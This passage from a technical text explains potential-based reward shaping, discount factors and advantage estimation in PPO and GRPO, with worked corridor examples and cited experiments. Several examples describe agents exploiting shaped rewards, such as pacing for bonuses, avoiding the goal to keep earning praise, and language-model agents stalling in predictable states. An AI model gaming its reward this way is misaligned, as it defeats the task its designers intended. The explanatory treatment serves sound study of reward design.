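The shaping terms cancel only if the shaping reward uses the same γ as the return. Designers may be tempted to omit γ and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because the correct formula can penalise progress. Müller and Kudenko show that with a positive potential, a small improvement earns a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, a step must raise the potential by more than about 1.01 to earn a positive one. With a negative potential, the agent can earn a small positive shaping reward for moving slightly away from the goal.

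Leaving out γ is the same as adding a second reward to the correct one:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The last term is a bonus the agent receives at every step for being in a state with high potential. Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, the two end cells have 0, and γ is 0.9. With the correct formula, walking straight to the station gives a shaped return of −1.1, and pacing between cells 2 and 3 gives −2. With the plain difference, walking straight gives −0.8 and pacing gives 0.53, so pacing becomes the better policy.

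The opposite mismatch, with discounting in the shaping reward but not in the return, can let an agent earn more by standing still than by solving the task. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the time limit was 324 steps. Both the shaping reward and the return used γ = 0.99, so the theorem applied. If the return had been undiscounted, an agent that stayed at the start until time ran out would have collected 0.01 per step, or 3.24 in total. An agent that reached the goal in 20 steps would have received a shaping return of about 1.1 and a task reward of 0.94, for a total of about 2.04.

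### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends in state e, the term γᴺΦ(e) remains in the return. The agent's actions influence where the episode ends, so a nonzero potential there can change the best policy. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent can enter either from a neighbouring state with a potential of 0. Its shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though only the second has a task reward.

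The repaired chain avoids this problem, even though its goal has a potential of 9, because it has only one final state and, without discounting, every completed episode gains the same 9. With discounting, even a constant final potential matters because it is multiplied by γᴺ, which depends on the episode's length.

Time limits create the same problem less visibly, because they can end an episode in any state. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has five moves. A power socket two cells to its left is worth 1 and ends the episode. A charging station ten cells to its right is worth 10, but the robot cannot reach it in time. There is no discounting, and the designer sets the potential to the number of cells the robot is to the right of its starting point. The socket has a potential of 0 because it is a final state.

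The robot's best policy for the task is to walk to the socket, which gives a task return of 1. Its shaping rewards on the way are −1 and +1, so its shaped return is also 1. If it walks right instead, it earns a shaping reward of 1 for each of the five moves, and time runs out while the potential is 5. Its shaped return is then 5, but its task return is 0. Shaping has changed the best policy, even though the shaping reward followed the formula at every step.

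Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The robot's fifth move to the right then earns 0 − 4 = −4, which cancels the rewards from the first four, and walking to the socket is again the best policy. The cell where the robot stopped keeps its usual potential in any episode that doesn't end there. In the finite-horizon proof in *Reward Shaping*, the equivalent step is to subtract the last potential from the final reward.

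Discounting shrinks the potential left over at a time limit of N steps by a factor of γᴺ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not set the potential to zero at their limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, so the leftover can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential. That is small compared with a task reward of up to 1, but with a limit of 50 steps the factor would be about 0.6.

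When a time limit cuts an episode short, the potential should be zero if the return stops there, but keep its usual value if the algorithm estimates the rest of the return. Müller and Kudenko agree with Grześ that the potential must be zero in this situation, but many actor-critic methods treat a time limit as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. Under the shaped reward, a correct estimate is V(e) − Φ(e), which already cancels the leftover potential. Setting the potential to zero as well would introduce an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

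When potentials are negative, such as minus the distance to the goal, the zero rule rewards the agent for entering any final state, even a bad one, because the potential rises to zero. In the lava grid, an agent halfway to the goal received a shaping reward of about +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding bring the same shaping return, and only success earns the task reward, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But an untrained agent hasn't yet learned this, and the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training, which would be a serious problem for a physical robot.

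### All the changes that preserve the best policies

The 1999 theorem identifies the additions that are safe in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the changes to a reward function that are safe in one given environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the original if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

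E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the original reward. Ψ is the value function of the new task. Optimal actions must achieve this value, and all others must fall short of it by any amount.

This set is much larger than the set of potential-based changes. In the corridor, the designer could replace the task reward with 0 for every move right and −0.001 for every move left. With Ψ = 0 everywhere, the condition holds and walking right is still the best policy. But the designer has to know the best move in every cell before writing such a reward, and in most tasks the agent is supposed to learn this.

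Such a reward also fails to preserve near-optimal policies. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks left into the stairwell has a return of −0.0019, close to the best possible return of 0. Under the task reward, it loses 0.9. Potential-based shaping keeps these gaps at their original size, which makes it safer for imperfectly trained agents.

Some algorithms also reward the policy for staying random, which encourages exploration. Three kinds of reward change preserve the whole ranking of policies, but Skalse and colleagues prove that, for one standard form of this objective, only two of them also leave the resulting policy the same. The third is rescaling the rewards. Doubling them all, for example, changes the policy because the bonus for randomness then counts for less.

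The guarantee covers policies but not individual episodes. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.5 for cell 2 and 0.75 for cell 3, a robot that starts in cell 3 and steps into the station has a task return of 1 and a shaped return of 0.25. One that starts in cell 2 and walks straight to the station has a task return of 0.9 and a shaped return of 0.4. The second episode has the higher shaped return only because its starting state has a lower potential. Skalse and colleagues show that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of complete episodes if all starting states have the same potential. Otherwise, a designer who selects the best episodes from a batch should rank them by task return.

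## What shaping does to a policy-gradient update

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best. In REINFORCE with complete returns, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, it doesn't change the average update either, only the noise around it. But it can change the direction of learning in algorithms that cut returns short or estimate part of them, as PPO usually does, and in a version of GRPO that normalises the reward for each step.

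### The potential as a baseline

REINFORCE weights each action by the return from that step onward. The shaping rewards from step t onward telescope just as they do over a whole episode. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return is

G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The potential is therefore a baseline. It depends on the state but not on the action, so its average contribution to the gradient is zero. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that the expected update is the same with and without potential-based shaping. They consider this a limitation, which is one reason they developed a method that learns how to combine the two rewards.

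In the corridor episode that went left, right, right, right, the returns were 0.729, 0.810, 0.900 and 1.000. With potentials of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in cells 1, 2 and 3, shaping changes them to 0.229, 0.560, 0.400 and 0.250. If the robot instead walks left twice into the stairwell, shaping changes its returns from 0 to −0.5 and −0.25, so the update makes both moves less probable.

Shaping lets failed episodes produce updates, but it doesn't solve the sparse-reward problem. In the 13-step corridor, where any step to the left ends the episode, a robot that fails has a shaped return of −Φ(s) from each cell s it visited, whether it stepped right or left there. The updates from failed episodes therefore favour neither direction on average, and the robot still has to reach the station before it can learn the way.

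In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derived the same identity for language models. They rewarded each token with its log-probability under a model trained to imitate example answers. Under their assumptions, this reward equals an underlying task reward plus the change in a value function V from one token to the next. With no discounting, the return from each token is then the task return minus V at that point, so both rewards have the same expected gradient.

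Li and colleagues tested a variant that adds the value terms back into the reward. In theory this changes only the baseline, but across four models and three benchmarks, the variant's win rate against the imitation-trained model was 1.8 to 8.9 percentage points lower than that of the version without those terms. They attribute the drop to noise in V.

Shaping lowers every policy's return by the same constant, so it doesn't change the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters. With exact gradients, an agent that starts from the same parameters follows the same path to the same local optimum as it would without shaping. Such shaping neither creates nor removes local optima. In the maze where a distance reward trapped the agent in a dead end, a distance potential would not have created the trap, but it would not have led the agent around the wall either.

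### A choice between two actions

A one-step task shows how potential-based shaping differs from other shaping rewards. The agent chooses action A, for a reward of 1, or action B, for a reward of 0.8, and the episode ends. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1+e⁻ʷ), which starts at 0.5. The first update to w, before it is multiplied by the learning rate, is 0.5 times the reward after A and −0.5 times the reward after B.

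| Change to the reward | Update after A | Update after B | Average update | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| Potential of 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Potential of 3 | −1.00 | +1.10 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Bonus of 0.3 for B | +0.50 | −0.55 | −0.025 | 0.525 |

With any potential, the average update is +0.05, towards the better action. The bonus for B changes it to −0.025, towards the worse one. The average update points towards the worse action at every value of p, because it equals p(1−p) times the difference between the two rewards, which is now −0.1. A smaller bonus of 0.1 would keep the direction correct but halve the average update.

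Averaging over more episodes can make up for the noise that a potential adds. Without shaping, the agent has to average over 81 episodes before the noise is as small as the average update, and with a potential of 3 it needs 441. The bonus for B makes the average update point in the wrong direction, and more episodes don't correct that.

### When a potential adds noise

Gupta and colleagues also worked out how a potential changes the noise in a one-step task like this. If ψ is the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action, the variance of the update changes by

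E[ ψ² (Φ² − 2Φr) ]

A positive potential that is more than twice the reward of every action therefore increases the variance. In the table, ψ² is 0.25 for both actions, so the variance increases whenever the potential exceeds 1.8, which is twice the average reward.

They point out that this can easily happen when a designer uses the optimal value function V* as the potential and the policy is still poor. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, for example, V* is more than twice the coin-flip policy's average return in cells 1 and 2, so it makes individual updates noisier there and reduces the noise only in cell 3. V*, the ideal potential according to Ng and colleagues, is therefore a poor baseline early in training. A potential close to the *current* policy's value function would work better, but that function changes as the agent learns.

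Even the current value function is not always the best baseline. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) cites a 1990 result by Dayan for one-step choices between two actions. The baseline that minimizes noise in the update weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. If action A earns 1, action B earns 0.8, and the agent chooses A 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.98, but the best baseline is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The rarer action's reward gets more weight because that action causes a larger update when it occurs. For long-running tasks, Weaver and Tao proved that the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1.

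### Truncated returns and learned critics

The potential cancels out of the average update only if the algorithm adds up rewards to the end of the episode. Suppose it counts only the next k rewards. The shaping rewards then add

γᵏΦ(sₜ₊ₖ) − Φ(sₜ)

The second term is still a baseline, but the first depends on the state the agent's actions led to and serves as an estimate of all the rewards the algorithm did not count.

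If a robot in cell 2 of the corridor counts only the reward for its next move, it gets 0 for either move without shaping and learns nothing. With the potentials above, moving right earns +0.175 and moving left earns −0.275, so the robot can learn to move toward the station before it has ever reached it. But counting only one reward also removes the protection against bad potentials. If the designer swapped the potentials of cells 1 and 3, a robot in cell 2 would learn to move away from the station.

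In actor-critic methods, the learned value function, or critic, estimates the uncounted rewards. Let V̂ be the estimate of a critic trained on shaped rewards. The one-step estimate of the advantage is

r + γ[Φ(s′) + V̂(s′)] − [Φ(s) + V̂(s)]

The potential and the critic appear in the update only as a sum, V̂ + Φ. If the critic's estimates start near zero, the sum starts near Φ, so a good potential starts it closer to V. Once the critic is accurate, V̂ equals V − Φ and the sum equals V for any potential. This is the actor-critic counterpart of Wiewiora's result about initial values. The difference in starting point probably also explains why the PPO agents in the lava grid learned sooner with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line one, since path length better approximates the value function.

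The choice of function approximator and exploration method can also keep an agent from reaching the optimum in reasonable time, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes.

### Generalised advantage estimation

An algorithm can use a critic after one step, after many, or not at all. The usual compromise comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Their estimator, called GAE, is itself a form of reward shaping. It starts from the critic's one-step error:

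δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is exactly the reward shaped with the potential Φ = V. Adding k of these errors, discounted by γ, telescopes to an estimate of the advantage that uses k real rewards and then the critic:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

GAE averages these estimates over all k, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The error δₜ₊ₗ is part of every estimate with k greater than l, so its total weight is (1−λ)(λˡ + λˡ⁺¹ + …) = λˡ. Together with the discount γˡ, this gives

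Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

GAE is therefore the sum of shaped rewards, discounted by γλ instead of γ. At λ = 1 the two discount factors match, the potential cancels except for −V(sₜ), and the result is the full return minus a baseline. At λ = 0 only the immediate shaped reward remains. For λ between 0 and 1, the values of later states cancel only partly, and the value of the state l steps ahead keeps a weight of γ(1−λ)(γλ)ˡ⁻¹.

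If a designer accidentally discounts the return differently from the shaping reward, the best policy can change. GAE uses different discounts deliberately, so that the critic can replace distant rewards. The mismatch does no harm if the critic is accurate.

### From a delayed effect to an immediate one

Suppose a robot at a junction chooses between two corridors with equal probability. The right corridor leads to a reward of 1, 20 steps after the choice, and the left corridor leads to no reward. With γ = 0.99, turning right is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 and turning left is worth 0, so the junction has a value of 0.409.

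Discounting the original rewards more steeply would weaken the signal. With λ = 0.95, the combined factor γλ is 0.9405, and the reward would count for only 0.9405²⁰ = 0.293 at the junction. With shaping and an accurate critic, steeper discounting loses none of the signal, because the robot receives all of it in the first shaped reward, which is 0.818 − 0.409 = +0.409 after turning right and −0.409 after turning left. All later shaped rewards are zero, even the one for the step that earns the 1, because the critic's estimates already include that reward.

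Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward at each later step. In the original task, the response to the choice of corridor comes 20 steps later. Shaping with the true value function moves the whole response to the first step. Later steps then contain only noise from other random events, which the steeper discount reduces. With these settings, GAE's effective horizon is about 1/(1−γλ) = 17 steps instead of 100.

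### When the critic is wrong

The table shows the average GAE estimate for turning right minus the average for turning left, with three critics. The correct difference is 0.818. The untrained critic gives every state a value of 0. The misleading critic gives a value of 0.8 to each of the 20 cells in the left-hand corridor and 0 to every other state.

| λ | Accurate critic | Untrained critic | Misleading critic |
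|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0 | −0.792 |
| 0.95 | 0.818 | 0.293 | −0.177 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.669 | 0.537 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

The untrained critic weakens the signal, and the misleading one reverses it at λ = 0.95 and below. Collecting more episodes does not correct this until the critic improves. At λ = 1, the critic's errors affect only the noise.

Schulman and colleagues got the best results with λ slightly below 1. The best range was 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged robot and 0.92 to 0.99 for the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. At λ = 0 the bias was too large for good performance. They also warned against updating the critic on a batch before using the same batch to update the policy. If the critic fitted that batch perfectly, every shaped reward would be zero and the policy would not change.

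The choice of λ needs more care when a language model's answers are long. For the first token of a 1,000-token answer, λ = 0.99 gives the last error, which contains the final reward, a weight of about 0.00004, so the update depends almost entirely on the critic. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. With a variant of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. It became stable at 0.99 after they restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, and it improved further when they trained the critic on the actual final rewards instead of targets based on its own predictions. They also set λ to 1 − 1/(0.4L) for an answer of L tokens, which gives the last error a weight of about 0.08 at the first token, whatever the length.

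### Normalised advantages in PPO

Many PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In a large batch, both numbers are nearly constant, so subtracting the mean acts as another baseline and dividing by the standard deviation rescales the learning rate. Potential-based shaping with full returns still leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, but can change the size of that update.

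Suppose an agent with no critic visits two states equally often, and in each state it chooses equally often between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.8. Without shaping, the standard deviation of the returns is 0.1, so normalisation turns the difference of 0.2 between the actions into 2. If the designer gives one state a potential of 0 and the other a potential of 10, the standard deviation rises to about 5 and the same difference becomes 0.04. The agent then learns 50 times more slowly, even though the average signal before normalisation is the same. An accurate critic would prevent this by learning to offset the potential.

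Normalisation can also make updates too large. As a policy approaches the optimum, its advantages should shrink towards zero, and so should its updates. Qi and colleagues point out that dividing by a small standard deviation turns the remaining errors into large updates, and that subtracting the mean can make a small positive advantage negative. Without normalisation, their model did about as well on its training problems and better on a separate set of competition problems.

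### Normalisation within a group

GRPO normalises rewards over the answers to a single prompt, which all start from the same state, s₀. If each answer has one total reward, with no discounting and a final potential of zero, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every total. Subtracting the group mean removes this constant, so shaping changes neither the direction of the update nor its noise.

With rewards for individual steps, the identity can fail. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes a version that normalises every step's reward by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the step rewards in the group, then adds up the results from the current step onward. With n steps left, the weight on an action is

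(Gₜ − μn)/σ

The agent can influence n by finishing sooner or later, so μn is not a proper baseline. Suppose two answers both fail, one after 5 steps and the other after 15, and the starting potential is −1. Each answer has a shaping return of +1, so potential-based shaping favours neither. But the mean reward per step is 2/20 = 0.1, so before division by σ, the first step has a weight of 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.5 in the short answer and 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5 in the long one. GRPO would therefore reinforce the short failure, or the long one if the starting potential were +1.

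This version of GRPO can also be noisier, because it uses the same baseline for all states with the same number of steps left. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train on social dialogues partly for this reason. At the same turn, different conversations can be in negotiation, reaching a compromise or failing, and a critic can give each of these states a different value.

Even without shaping, dividing by σ changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is small when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, so those prompts gain weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO maximises 2·arcsin√p for each prompt instead of the success rate p. A small improvement then counts five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. The effect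 is weaker in small groups, and a formula in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) implies that with eight answers per group, the weights differ by a factor of at most about 1.5. For any single prompt, the function still rises with the success rate, so the direction of the average update remains correct.

Evidence that the division helps is mixed. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that normalising per prompt improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no detectable difference at 7 billion. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's reasoning model, compared normalisation by group, normalisation by minibatch and no normalisation, and found no significant difference.

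### Groups in which every attempt fails

Dividing by σ becomes dangerous when a small shaping reward is the only thing that differs within a group. If all eight attempts fail, the task reward is the same for each, and σ is just the spread of the shaping returns. If that spread is 0.01, GRPO multiplies the differences by 100. In a group with one success worth 1, σ is about 0.33 and the multiplier is about 3. Reducing the weight of the shaping reward doesn't help in groups where every attempt fails, because σ shrinks by the same factor.

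Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the consequences in language-model agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent predicted its next observation and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards totaled at most 0.1 per episode, while success earned 10. The table gives the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model at the end of training, with one run for each combination.

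| Prediction reward | Division by σ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |

In the run that collapsed, the agent learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly until its 50 steps ran out. Weights of 0.03 and 0.01 led to the same collapse. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed when trained with both the prediction reward and the division.

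The prediction reward looks like potential-based shaping, but its potential depends on the agent's own predictions, so the 1999 theorem does not cover it. The theorem does not cover the division by σ either. Without that division, adding the prediction reward neither hurt nor improved performance. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6%.

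## How far ahead the learner looks

The discount factor determines whether an agent does better to take a small bonus now or wait for a larger reward. Suppose the agent can have either a bonus of 1 immediately or a reward of 10 in 50 steps. At γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05, so waiting is better, but at γ = 0.95 it is worth only 0.77, so taking the bonus is better. The two options are equal in value at about γ = 0.955, an effective horizon of 22 steps.

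A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly favours a shorter horizon, as the chain with a loop showed, although the preceding point seems to favour a longer one. If the agent can stay where it is and receive 0.03 at every step, staying forever is worth 0.03/(1−γ).

| γ | Effective horizon | 10 in 50 steps | 1 now | 0.03 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 |
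| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 6.05 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 9.51 | 1 | 30.00 |

The distant reward is worth more than the repeated bonus only if the discount factor γ is between about 0.943 and 0.996. At lower values the distant reward is discounted too heavily, and at higher values the bonuses add up to more. A larger bonus narrows this range from both ends. If the bonus is above about 0.073 per step, no discount factor makes the distant reward worth more.

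### Discount factors that are too low or too high

Even without shaping, a low discount factor can make an agent prefer a policy that earns less total reward. In an example from *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020), going left earns 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, while going right earns nothing now and 2 at the next step. Going right earns twice the total reward, but going left has the higher discounted return if γ is below 1/3. Blackwell proved in 1962 that tasks like this have a critical discount factor, above which the best discounted policy also has the highest total reward.

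Tessler and Mannor also describe a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle, where it gives −0.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and gets a total of −11, although walking to the goal would give −6.5. Here a longer horizon gets the agent to leave the puddle, because every step in it has a negative reward.

In theory, a designer who cares about total reward could set γ to 1. Tessler and Mannor tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They trained it with TD3 five times at each of eight discount factors and measured the undiscounted total reward.

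| γ | Effective horizon | Standard reward | Learned replacement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 steps | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 steps | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | Whole episode | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With the standard reward, the best horizon was only a tenth of the episode's length. At γ = 1, the agent trained on exactly the quantity the researchers measured, yet it scored less than half as much as at γ = 0.99. The researchers attribute this to noise, which grows as distant rewards get more weight. The best discount factor therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

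The last column shows the method the paper is named after. A second network learns a replacement reward whose discounted sum ranks recorded stretches of behaviour in the same order as their total original reward. The agent then trains on the replacement. The method helped most at short horizons, more than tripling the score at γ = 0.97. At γ = 0.99 the gain was about 7%, which could be chance with five runs, and at γ = 1 the method did not help.

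In one construction that proves such rewards exist, Tessler and Mannor add (1−γ) times the value of the next state, meaning the best policy's undiscounted return from that state. A designer who leaves γ out of potential-based shaping adds a term of the same form. In the corridor example, that mistake made pacing better than reaching the station. But when the potential is the undiscounted value function, the extra term exactly compensates for the agent's discounting. In the example with two directions, it raises the immediate reward to 1 for left and 2 for right, so even an agent with γ = 0 goes right.

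### Long games of Dota 2

Some tasks need a much longer horizon than Hopper. While training OpenAI Five, its team of agents for Dota 2, OpenAI gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. This increased the half-life of a reward, the delay at which it counts for half its value, from 46 seconds of play to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

Even five minutes is short compared with a whole game. The agents took 7.5 steps per second, so a win after 45 minutes is about 20,000 steps from the start. At the first step, that win is worth about 0.2% of its full value with γ = 0.9997 and practically nothing with γ = 0.998. In the opening minutes, the agents therefore had to learn mostly from the shaped rewards they received during play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper on the system, notes that these rewards probably influenced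 the agents' style of play.

According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agents at first preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. They either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. Over time, they learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind. A longer horizon would encourage this change, but the researchers also altered the game version, the network and the rewards during the ten months of training, so the cause is uncertain.

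The final system won 99.4% of its 7,257 public games, so shaping and a long horizon can work together at a very large scale. This result doesn't establish that five minutes was the right half-life. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the environment, and it beat the first in over 98% of games even though OpenAI had not yet raised its horizon to the final setting.

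The long horizon also relied heavily on the critic. OpenAI used generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, so the combined factor γλ gave the observed rewards an effective horizon of about 20 steps, or less than three seconds. Nearly all the information about later rewards had to come from the critic.

### Rewards from human trainers

People who reward an agent by hand tend to create the loops that make a long horizon dangerous. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents whose only reward came from a person pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Some were teaching Tetris to agents that rarely cleared a line.

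If a trainer's praise outweighs the criticism over some loop, the agent gains net reward each time it repeats the loop. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. With an average reward of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, such a loop is worth about 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so the agent may earn more reward by avoiding it. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action that the trainer is likely to praise most, and the loop has no extra value.

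The first test, by Knox and Stone, used the mountain car task and models of 19 people's rewards from an earlier experiment. They trained agents on each model at different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the poor performance came from the objective they were maximising. However, the trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given different rewards to a learner that looked further ahead.

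A second experiment removed this problem by assigning each trainer an agent with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers had to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The agent learned a model of the trainer's rewards, which it used to plan its moves. Success again fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who criticised more than they praised.

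The loops caused much less trouble when the task continued after the robot reached the goal. In a third experiment, the robot returned to the start after each success and could keep earning praise. Performance was then similar at every discount factor below 1.

The far-sighted agents also learned more about the goal itself. Knox and Stone blocked the route near its end and tested the agents that had learned it. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The short-sighted agents had learned which moves the trainer liked, but those moves no longer led to the water.

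These agents could update the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mainly updated nearby states, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, whose values were still zero. Their results favour short-sighted learning for episodic tasks with a goal. A longer horizon has advantages in continuing tasks, but only if the agent can plan well beyond its immediate surroundings.

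### The reward horizon

An agent can afford to look only a few steps ahead if the rewards in those steps already identify the best action. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold at every state that the best policy visits:

1. An agent that plans only H steps ahead finds the right first action, except for a small chance of error.
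2. The best plan of that length beats its competitors by enough, relative to the noise, for the agent to tell them apart from a reasonable number of trials.

The reward horizon depends on the task and its rewards, whereas the designer chooses the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). In the 13-step corridor where any step left ends the episode, the reward horizon is 13, because a robot at the start has to plan 13 steps ahead to find any reward. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 move sequences of that length. A shaping reward of 0.1 for each step right reduces the reward horizon to 1, so the robot has only two moves to compare.

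Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm can exploit this. It tries every plan of length H from a state until it is confident of the best first action, then continues along the route it has found. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H. It also depends on the number of states along the best policy's routes, but not on the total number of states, which is often much larger.

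The researchers also tested the idea with Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. The walker received a shaping reward after every action, every 5 actions, every 15 actions, or not at all. They counted the episodes until it walked 11 metres on average.

| Shaping reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
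| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The walker learned faster when it received feedback sooner, but longer intervals also reduced the total shaping reward. At the end of each interval, it received the average of the shaping rewards rather than their sum, so an interval of 15 actions cut the total to about a fifteenth. This smaller reward may explain part of the slowdown.

A short reward horizon makes the best policy under the shaped reward easy to find, whether or not that policy does the task. Frequent rewards alone do not guarantee a short horizon. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is frequent but does not show where the goal is. Their method learns the shaped reward and the discount factor γ together, searching for a combination with a high task return after subtracting a penalty proportional to γ. The penalty favours rewards that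 work at a short horizon.

### The missing discount in the policy gradient

Most implementations of the policy gradient drop the factor γᵗ from the update at step t, although they still discount the rewards within each action value Q. The average update is then

E[ Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The practical reason for dropping the factor γ^t is that the agent would otherwise learn very little from the later part of a long episode. At γ = 0.99, the exact formula gives step 500 a weight of 0.0066. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for dropping the factor.

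Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the usual update need not be the gradient of any function. In the first state of their two-step example, the agent continues with probability p₁ and otherwise ends the episode. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability has its own parameter, and the expected discounted return is γp₁p₂. Both components of the true gradient contain a factor of γ, but the usual update omits it from the component for the second state's parameter.

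If the update were the slope of some landscape, the height gained between two points would be the same by any route. Let γ = 0.5, and raise both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding up the slopes along the way gives

p₁ first, then p₂: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

p₂ first, then p₁: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.38

The totals differ, so no such landscape exists. They would agree only at γ = 1. They differ because the usual update improves the value of each state the agent visits without fully accounting for how the policy changes which states it visits, as *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also notes.

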